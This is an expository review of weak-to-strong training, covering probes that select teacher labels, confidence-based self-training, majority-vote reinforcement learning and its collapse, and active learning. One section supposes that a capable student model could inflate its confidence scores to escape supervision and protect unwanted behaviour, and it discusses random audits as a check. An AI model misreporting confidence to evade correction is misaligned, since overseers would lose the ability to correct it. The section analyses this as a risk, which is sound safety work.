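A probe can in principle give a low score to an answer that the teacher repeats every time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether training on labels selected by a probe produces better students. Their probe, which they call a trust function, is a small neural network that takes as input the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. They trained it on questions with known answers and used it to rank the teacher's labels on other questions.

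| Task | Teacher | Probe trained on | Labels ranked | AUROC | Purity of selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | Five other multiple-choice sets | 0.92 | 98% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 0.83 | 69% |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B | Lichess puzzles | Other Lichess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

On chess, a probe that used the last token of the question had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.96 for a probe that used the answer in the same test. The answer probe must therefore detect more than which puzzles are hard.

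All the selection methods kept the same number of labels. On the knowledge questions, this was the number of labels the teacher had got right, up to 2,000 per dataset. The researchers needed the true labels to count these, so in practice a team would have to estimate the number by checking a sample.

The paper reports its results as "recovery", which is easy to confuse with PGR:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{trained student}-\text{untrained student}}{\text{student with true labels}-\text{untrained student}}$$

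PGR measures improvement from the teacher's score, while recovery measures it from the student's score before training. The two can differ greatly when the student starts out much better than its teacher. On the knowledge questions, the teacher OLMo2-1B scored 43.1%. The student OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on random weak labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. With random weak labels, its recovery is 12% but its PGR is 83%. Even without any training, the student would have a PGR of 81%, so a recovery of 96% in one paper is not comparable to a PGR of 96% in another.

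### Results on knowledge questions

The first column of results below averages the accuracy of eight students on all five multiple-choice sets. The second covers only SciQ (science questions) and SocialIQA (questions about social situations).

| Labels selected by | All five sets | SciQ and SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 71.8% | 73.6% |
| Token confidence | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Token confidence, with five solved examples in the prompt | 73.4% | 74.6% |
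| Probe | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| True labels, random questions | 74.3% | 74.9% |

Over all five sets, choosing labels with the probe worked nearly as well as using true labels, while choosing them by ordinary token confidence worked no better than choosing at random. But the result probably overstates how well the probe works on new datasets. With the Qwen teacher, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, but at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC. Such near-perfect scores are surprising because the teacher gets only 39% of OpenBookQA right.

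Overlap between the datasets is a likely explanation for the high AUROC. MMLU has about 16,000 questions of its own, plus a separate training file of about 100,000 questions collected from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the high AUROC to the size of their MMLU training data, which they put at about 100,000 questions. If they used the separate file, the probe had already seen the correct answers to many of the questions whose labels it later ranked.

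On the two sets without this problem, the probe's lead over token confidence with solved examples shrinks to 0.2 points. Token confidence is worth trying first, because it needs only five solved examples while the probe needs thousands of checked answers.

The probe also has to match the type of task. The chess probe failed on multiple-choice questions, and a general probe trained on about a million of the teacher's next-word predictions didn't give reliable results either.

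### Results on mathematics and chess

In mathematics, the students were trained with reinforcement learning. They wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final answer matched the teacher's label. The table shows their accuracy on AIME competition problems.

| Labels selected by | Qwen3-4B, teacher 1.7B | Qwen3-8B, teacher 1.7B | Qwen3-8B, teacher 4B | Qwen3-8B, teacher 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
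| (No training) | 10.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Random choice | 19.6% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Token confidence | 20.7% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Stated confidence | 18.7% | 25.9% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| Probe | 22.0% | 26.6% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| True labels | 22.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 28.4% |

The probe came closest to true labels each time, but for the 8-billion-parameter student it beat random choice by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Training on almost any labels produced most of the gain. (The random choice was not quite random, since it took account of how accurate the model was at each level of difficulty.)

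The chess students learned to copy the teacher's moves on 50,000 selected puzzles. Before training, none of them could solve a puzzle in the required format.

| Student | Random choice | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Probe | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 11.5% | 7.3% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 17.9% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 31.8% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
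| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 33.4% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 39.9% | 37.7% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 38.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selecting labels by the teacher's stated confidence worked worse than choosing them at random for four of the five Qwen students. For the smallest, recovery was 49% with confidence-based selection and 71% with random selection. A score with no information would have done about as well as random choice, so the labels this teacher gave high confidence must have been worse or less useful than average.

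The probe beat true labels for four Qwen students but fell 12 or 13 points short for the two larger OLMo students, which had a different teacher, OLMo2-1B. Purity was 93% for that teacher, so wrong labels can't easily explain the gap. These students may have needed harder puzzles that their teacher couldn't solve.

The accuracy of the random labels is unclear. The paper gives the Qwen teacher's accuracy as 6.9%. But in the threshold test, the probe kept 16.1% of a pool, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong, so the teacher must have been right on at least 14% of that pool.

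Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each chess student as the next teacher, moving up through the Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest student reached 48.2% at the end of this chain. The same model reached 44.1% when trained on selected labels directly from the smallest teacher, 46.1% with selected labels from the 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 39.1% at the end of a chain that used randomly chosen labels.

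The chain beats training on 50,000 true labels, which gave 40%, but this comparison doesn't count the labels used to train the probes. The chess probe was apparently trained on 50,000 puzzles with known answers, and each new teacher needs its own probe. A team with that many true labels could also train the student on them directly. Probes can be trained on fewer puzzles, but they are less accurate. In one test, cutting the training set from 50,000 puzzles to 1,000 lowered AUROC from 0.96 to 0.84.

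### Why the selected puzzles made better students

The probe mostly selected easy puzzles with correct labels. Two further experiments help separate the effects of difficulty and label accuracy. In one, the researchers drew puzzles at random but matched the difficulty of the probe's selection. In the other, they kept the probe's selection but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones.

| Training set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
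|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, teacher's labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, teacher's labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Probe's selection, teacher's labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Probe's selection, true labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, true labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the gain in the smallest of these students and about a third of the gain in the next smallest. They made the two largest slightly worse, so puzzle difficulty can't explain the result in general.

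Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from which examples the probe selects. The last two rows are the most direct test of this, because both use true labels. The smallest and largest students scored higher when trained on the probe's selection, by 1.8 and 3.7 points, but the two in between scored slightly lower. For Qwen3-4B, correct labels seem to matter most, since replacing the teacher's labels with true ones on random puzzles raised accuracy by 9.3 points. Differences of one or two points may be noise, since Qwen3-1.7B scored 27.4% after training on 25,000 selected puzzles but 25.4% after 50,000.

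Correcting the 4.7% of selected labels that the dataset marked as wrong never helped. Many of those labels were probably not errors. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, often rated the teacher's move above the official solution.

They also found that the selected puzzles push the student's parameters in more similar directions during training. This could help the student learn faster, but it might also happen simply because the selected puzzles are easy and similar, without causing any faster learning.

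### When uninformative rewards also work

A separate objection applies to the mathematics results. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. If a Qwen model improves whatever the rewards are, its improvement on filtered labels is weak evidence that the filter helped.

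Uzunoğlu and colleagues responded by training a student from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, because Shao and colleagues had found Llama models much less prone to this effect. The teacher was Gemma 3 1B, and each method selected 500 problems from MATH. The student scored 45.8% on the test before training. Training lowered this to 43.0% with randomly chosen labels, 41.3% with labels selected by token confidence, and 44.2% with labels selected by stated confidence. Training on labels selected by the probe raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from training on true labels.

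This result is the strongest evidence for the probe in mathematics, since here poor labels did harm and only the probe avoided it. But it comes from only one pair of models, and it doesn't show how much of the Qwen3 students' improvement came from the labels. A run with random rewards on the same problems would show that, but the paper doesn't report one.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues point to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to test problems that the model had seen in pretraining. It found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorised test problems in Qwen3-8B, one of the students in the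 probe experiments, but not in Llama or OLMo.

Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help without memorisation, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that in OLMo-2 random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. A model from outside the Qwen family is therefore a helpful but imperfect control. The comparison between selection methods remains fair, because every student had the same opportunity to benefit from reinforcement learning itself, but the high recovery figures for Qwen3 shouldn't be read as a measure of label quality.

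### Which wrong labels do harm

Reinforcement learning is also unusually tolerant of some wrong labels. In the method that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used, the student writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the training update for each solution depends on how its reward *r* compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If the label is wrong and no solution reaches that wrong answer, every reward is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which only 37% of the labels were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were correct, because the student's wrong answers rarely matched the wrong labels. This may explain why the Qwen3 students did almost as well with 69% purity as with true labels.

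A wrong label does harm when the student makes the same mistake as the teacher, because the reward then reinforces that mistake. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors didn't help, even when it used the true error rates.

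Confident errors are likely to be of this harmful kind, particularly when the teacher and student belong to the same model family and learned from similar data. A confidence filter removes scattered mistakes first, so confident errors make up a larger share of the wrong labels that remain. None of the selection experiments tested students separately on the questions their teachers had confidently got wrong, so a high average score could hide mistakes the student learned from its teacher.

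## Letting the student's own confidence replace a teacher's label

A filter on the teacher's confidence doesn't take the student's answers into account. In weak-to-strong training, the student is the more capable model, so on some questions its answer is right and the teacher's label is wrong. Training on that label can teach the student a mistake it wouldn't otherwise make. The alternative is to train on the student's own answer, instead of the label or alongside it, when the student is confident.

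### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on 22 yes-or-no language tasks, with labels from smaller models. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label. They added a second term, which penalises it for departing from its own current prediction:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

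Here *f* is the student's probability of "yes", *f_w* is the teacher's, and *f̂* is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the gap between a prediction and its target. The two terms are equivalent to training on a single blended target:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$$

The weight *α* starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task from the weak labels before its own predictions are given much weight.

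Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.20 while the student gives it 0.90. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.20 instead. The pull is proportional to the gap between prediction and target, and the extra term shrinks that gap from 0.70 to 0.10, so the pull is a seventh as strong. The wrong label still lowers the student's confidence, but only towards 0.80, so the student still answers "yes".

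The same calculation can override a correct label. If the teacher gives the right answer 80% and the student gives it 10%, the target for that answer is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the student keeps its mistake. The loss should help only if the student is right more often than the teacher when they disagree.

The student's degree of confidence matters little, because its predictions are rounded to "yes" or "no" and one just above the cut-off counts as much as one near 100%. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch became "yes". This stops the student from satisfying the second term by giving every question the same answer, but it requires knowing roughly how common each label is.

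With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, training with the term worked slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Students trained with it copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and on a few tasks their accuracy was higher than their rate of agreement with the teacher. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

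### Choosing question by question

The auxiliary loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses the student's answer only where it is likely to be right. The student is Qwen-14B, and its task is to judge whether a proposed answer is correct.

They first train the student to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, on ARC, a set of school science questions with true labels. When P(IK) for a new question is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer and ignores the teacher. Below 0.8, it trains on the weak label after an adjustment called graph smoothing, which moves the label towards those of similar questions in the same batch:

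$$\text{new label}=0.9\times\text{weak label}+0.1\times\text{weighted average over the batch}$$

The average includes the student's own labels and gives more weight to questions with more similar internal representations. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the average is 90%, the new label is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%. The adjustment is at most 10 percentage points, so it can change which answer gets the higher probability only if the teacher's probability was between about 44% and 56%.

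The tests were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense reading comprehension).

| Teacher and test | Teacher's accuracy | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, auxiliary loss | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 21% | 27% | 35% |
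| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 21% | 21% | 45% |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the teacher, the student trained with the auxiliary loss scored 62.2%, below its teacher. A student trained on all the weak labels scored only 65.9%, a point above the teacher, so its own predictions were hardly better than the labels they would replace. The auxiliary loss reinforces those predictions, which probably made the student's errors harder to correct. The selective method reached 68.6%, far below the 89.9% scored by a student trained on true labels.

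Lang, Huang and Li also compared their method with four other training losses. It beat the best of these by about one point in four of the six tests, by 2.4 points on BoolQ with GPT-2 and by 0.1 points on BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B. They report no error margins, so the smaller leads may be noise.

### How much comes from the extra true labels

The selective student has an advantage over its competitors because it also trains on true labels from ARC. We can estimate how much this matters from one of the paper's variants, in which the student learns to predict P(IK) from the ARC labels but never uses the prediction, and trains on every weak label as usual. The table gives accuracy with Qwen-1.8B as the teacher.

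| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Smoothing only, no P(IK) | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| P(IK) trained but not used | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Selection by P(IK), no smoothing | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

The full method gains about 2.5 points on each test. Training on the ARC labels without using them for selection gives 75% of that gain on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA, and it matches or beats the auxiliary loss on all three. Selection then adds 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points respectively, and smoothing adds a little more.

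So the extra labels probably account for more than half of the improvement on two of the three tests. A fairer comparison would give every method the same ARC labels. The smoothing result is also puzzling, because smoothing alone raised accuracy on SciQ by 1.8 points while changing each label by at most 0.1. Either slightly softer labels help for some other reason, or results vary between runs by about as much as the effects in the table.

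The method also depends on P(IK) working on the new questions. A P(IK) score trained on ARC had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on the other two tests, but only 0.48 on GSM8K, no better than chance. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore pick school mathematics questions more or less at random.

A further problem is that P(IK) may partly measure whether the proposed answer looks right. Among the paper's sample questions, the three with a P(IK) above 99% all have a correct proposed answer, such as "cancer" for the disease that follows when cells divide out of control. The three with a P(IK) around 13% all have a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples prove little, but if the pattern holds, the student would mostly keep its own "yes" labels and leave the doubtful cases to the weaker model.

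### Training with no teacher at all

A model can also label questions itself, keep the labels it is confident in and train on those. Researchers call these pseudo-labels and were using them for image classifiers by 2013 (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). Shi and colleagues' student models also used this method when they relabelled the questions that their teachers' filter had discarded.

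In the earlier label-budget example, the model was highly confident in 600 of 1,000 answers, and 30 of those were wrong. If it trains on all 600, it will tend to become more confident in the 30 wrong answers as well as the 570 right ones. The wrong answers then pass the filter again in the next round with higher scores, and no step in the procedure can remove them. The model may still improve overall if what it learns from the 570 right answers carries over to the other 400 questions.

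Since 2025, researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to replace a teacher's labels with the model's own confidence. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times. The most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. The model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (expert-level science) |
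|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Part of the Qwen models' gain may not come from the labels, since Qwen models, unlike Llama models, also improve a lot with random rewards. Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence that the votes carry information.

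Other methods reward certainty directly instead of taking a vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards the model when its next-token probabilities are far from uniform, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy.

### How a confident error becomes a training target

He and colleagues worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that match the majority. If training ran to its optimum with the label held fixed, the new share would be

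$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

where *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. In other words, training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, whether or not the answer is right. A real update goes only part of the way, but repeated updates take *p* towards 1 as long as the same answer stays in the lead.

Suppose that on each of two questions, the model's most common answer gets 40% of the samples, the second most common gets 35%, and the rest are scattered. The correct answer is the second most common one on question A and the most common one on question B. The table shows how often the model is right as the odds of the most common answer double.

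| Doublings | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 57% | 41% |
| 3 | 9% | 84% | 47% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 49% |

Average accuracy rises throughout, although the model has nearly lost the ability to answer question A correctly. A small initial lead was enough for the model to become confident in the wrong answer.

Taking more samples per question doesn't help here. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by a small sample from errors the model would make with any number of samples. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. By their bound, the majority is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 samples and at least 99% of the time with 257. They also point out that, without outside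 labels, you can't tell a decisive wrong majority from a reliable one.

At first, the model's answers are scattered, which partly protects it from wrong labels. In Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME problems, the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers on average, so a wrong label rewarded few of them. If a wrong label matches 17% of the answers and another 5% are right, 78% of the rewards are still correct, because the remaining answers are wrong and get no reward. This protection disappears as the model becomes more confident. Once the wrong answer makes up 90% of the samples, at most 10% of the rewards are correct. When every sample agrees, all the rewards are equal, so the usual training update is zero and the error stays.

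*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, and counted 0.7% as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, 53.8% were degraded and 0.2% learned, yet accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems that ended up degraded or had always been wrong for this model, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Only 0.8% degraded for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of these problems.

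These categories probably exaggerate the harm. "Learned" seems to require a problem to go from almost never right to right, while "degraded" appears to include partial drops in accuracy. If every degraded Llama problem had ended up completely wrong, final accuracy could have been at most about 46%.

### Why some models still improve beyond their own votes

Zuo and colleagues found that training raised accuracy above that of the initial majority vote, by more than 20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of competition problems. This could not happen if training only amplified the answers that were already leading. Learning on one question probably changes the model's answers to others, including which answer leads.

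He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on one problem at a time, with low entropy as the reward. Out of 25 problems, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of its answers. They also trained it on six problems for which the most highly rewarded answer was mostly wrong. Each time, the model still learned to solve the two problems that had gone from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so it may already have been close to solving them.

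They also selected 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still improved. The improvement could come from real transfer between problems or from the same tendency that lets Qwen models improve with random rewards. It doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless, because the model settled firmly on wrong answers to the problems it trained on.

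### Collapse

Longer training on more questions can fail much more severely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that a majority-vote reward initially worked about as well as true labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a set of about 17,000 problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward because identical answers always match the majority.

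He et al. compared five rewards based on votes or certainty. Accuracy declined slowly with the majority-vote and self-certainty rewards. When the reward was the probability of the whole text, the model wrote ever shorter answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

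Collapse also depends on the number of questions. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. With *N* questions, what the model learns about any one question gets about 1/*N* of the training signal, but a general habit, such as preferring a certain number, gets some signal from every question. With enough questions, the shared habit can take over before the individual answers have settled. In a small network, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared component and caused it again by putting the component back.

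Several methods reduce these problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues lower the reward while a question's majority answer keeps changing, and sometimes skip questions where it has changed and then settled. This cut the share of degraded problems for Llama 3.2 3B from 60.2% to 28.0%. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes supervision from a second version of the data and from a separate copy of the model. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, replace the majority vote with a graded measure of consensus and report an average gain of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for the plain vote.

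Such changes have limits without outside information. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in a simplified model that a bonus for varied answers, if it favours none of them, can keep the right answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority. On MATH-500, such a bonus made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but lowered the accuracy of a single answer. Keeping the right answer among the samples is useful only if something else, such as an expert or a program that checks the result, can later pick it out. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of true labels to decide when to stop training.

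### Could a student influence its own supervision?

Another objection to these methods, which none of the experiments tested, is that a student whose confidence decides when it gets supervision partly controls what it learns. In the selective method, the student doesn't receive the teacher's label when its P(IK) is high. Suppose a model tends to approve code with a certain kind of security flaw, and its developers would want to correct this. If its confidence is high on those cases, it will train on its own approvals and never receive the teacher's objections.

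An ordinary confident error has this effect, but a capable model might also raise its score selectively to protect certain behaviour. To do so, it would have to recognise the relevant cases and be able to influence the score. Training P(IK) on true labels makes this harder, but only for questions similar to those in the training set. Lang, Huang and Li acknowledge that P(IK) might not be fully robust, citing research in which strong models deceived weaker supervisors.

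A natural reply is that random audits would expose misreporting. After the student has given its confidence scores, a supervisor could check a random sample of the high-confidence answers and compare their error rate with the expected one. The student couldn't be honest about only the audited answers, because it wouldn't know in advance which ones would be checked.

How well an audit detects misreported confidence depends on how the misreporting is distributed. If misreporting raised the error rate among high-confidence answers from 5% to 6%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the extra errors were all in one topic and raised its error rate to 50%, 20 checks within that topic would be enough, but the auditor would have to think of checking it.

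The audit also needs someone who can tell whether an answer is right. People often can't in the situation that weak-to-strong training simulates, and an auditor who shares the teacher's mistakes would mark some of the student's correct answers as errors. Audits are therefore most convincing on questions whose answers someone can eventually establish, by running the code or paying for a long expert review. Auditing those questions is worthwhile even if no model ever misreports its confidence, because it also finds wrong answers in which the model really was confident.

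## Buying labels for the questions a model is unsure of

A student model that uses its own confident answers as labels still needs labels for the other questions, and good labels are expensive. Active learning usually means buying labels for the questions the model is least sure of. Researchers usually compare this with buying the same number of labels for randomly chosen questions.

### The loop

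A team starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, then repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on all the labels it has so far.
2. Use the trained model to score every item in the pool.
3. Buy labels for the items with the lowest confidence.
4. Add those items to the training set and start again, until the budget runs out.

Researchers call this uncertainty sampling. The simplest score, known as least confidence, is one minus the probability of the model's preferred label:

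$$u(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x)$$

Other scores can rank items differently. Suppose the model gives three possible labels probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for one item, and 50%, 25% and 25% for another. Both items have a least-confidence score of 0.50. Margin sampling picks the item with the smallest gap between its top two labels, so it would choose the first. Entropy sampling would choose the second, which has an entropy of 1.50 bits compared with 1.23 for the first.

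### Uncertainty that a label can't remove

A model may be unsure because it lacks knowledge that a label would supply, which is called epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty. It may also be unsure because the question has no single right answer, which is called aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguous inputs and conflicting annotations among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both reasonable answers.

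A confidence score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty because it depends on how the model spreads its probability, whatever the reason for the spread. Suppose a model gives each of two comments a 50% chance of being abusive. One contains an insult that the model has never seen but every expert would recognise. The other is a joke on which experts are evenly split. Uncertainty sampling treats the two labels as equally worth buying, even though the first would teach the model a new insult and the second would be close to a coin toss.

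In principle, an ensemble can separate them. An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or samples of the data. Its members should disagree where they lack knowledge and agree that a toss-up is a toss-up. A standard score, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), takes the entropy of the members' average prediction and subtracts their average entropy:

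$$U(x)=H\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Bigr)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

Suppose two members of an ensemble of four give the unfamiliar insult a 95% chance of being abusive and the other two give it 5%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0.29 bits, so *U* is 0.71 bits. If all four give the joke 50%, *U* is 0. The method fails if all the members make the same prediction on unfamiliar examples.

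Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much the mixing matters. They wrote 539 questions in three versions. One had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 confidence scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the five models, on a scale where 0 means dropping the least confident answers works no better than dropping answers at random, and 1 means the score ranks the answers perfectly.

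| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse in the second and third columns than in the first. Stated confidence was one of the best scores when only one answer was acceptable, but its performance fell the most when several were.

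Ambiguous questions are also hard to detect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores from Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. The scores identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, barely above chance. Classifiers trained on the model's activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that scores based on ensembles or on agreement between samples are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when there is no irreducible uncertainty.

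Another approach is to clarify the question and ask again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced uncertainty most for questions that its method classed as ambiguous, and least for those where it found a lack of knowledge. So clarifying a question can reduce uncertainty that is irreducible for the question as written. If experts disagree about whether jokes count as abuse, a clearer labelling guideline may settle more cases than buying more labels.

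### Labels that settle what the task is

Some of the best results for active learning come from cases where the first labels leave the task unclear. If nearly every training photograph shows a waterbird over water or a landbird on land, a classifier could learn to recognise either the bird or the background. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, compared uncertainty sampling with random selection on four datasets with similar ambiguity. They used pretrained image models for three of the datasets and RoBERTa-Large, a language model, for the fourth, which contains reviews.

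| Task | Labels, approximately | Gain in accuracy, points | Labels random selection needed, relative to uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 300 | 11 | 5 times |
| Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 1,500 | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Whether a photograph contains a person | 300 | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Star rating of an Amazon review | 100 | 1 | 1.3 times |

On the bird photographs, uncertainty sampling chose far more mismatched images, such as a landbird over water, than random selection did. Those are the photographs whose labels show whether the bird or the background matters. Accuracy on them rose by about 25 points.

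The evidence for text is weaker, since there was only one text dataset and the gain was small. In the last row, accuracy was already rising slowly, so a one-point gain was equivalent to having 30% more labels. A large saving in labels can therefore mean only a small improvement in the model.

### Choosing a few worked examples

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, applied the idea without training a model. They chose four to eight questions for a person to solve step by step, then put the solutions in the prompt before every test question. To choose them, they had the model answer up to 1,000 candidate questions ten times each. Their disagreement score is the number of distinct answers *h* divided by the number of samples *k*:

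$$u=\frac{h}{k}$$

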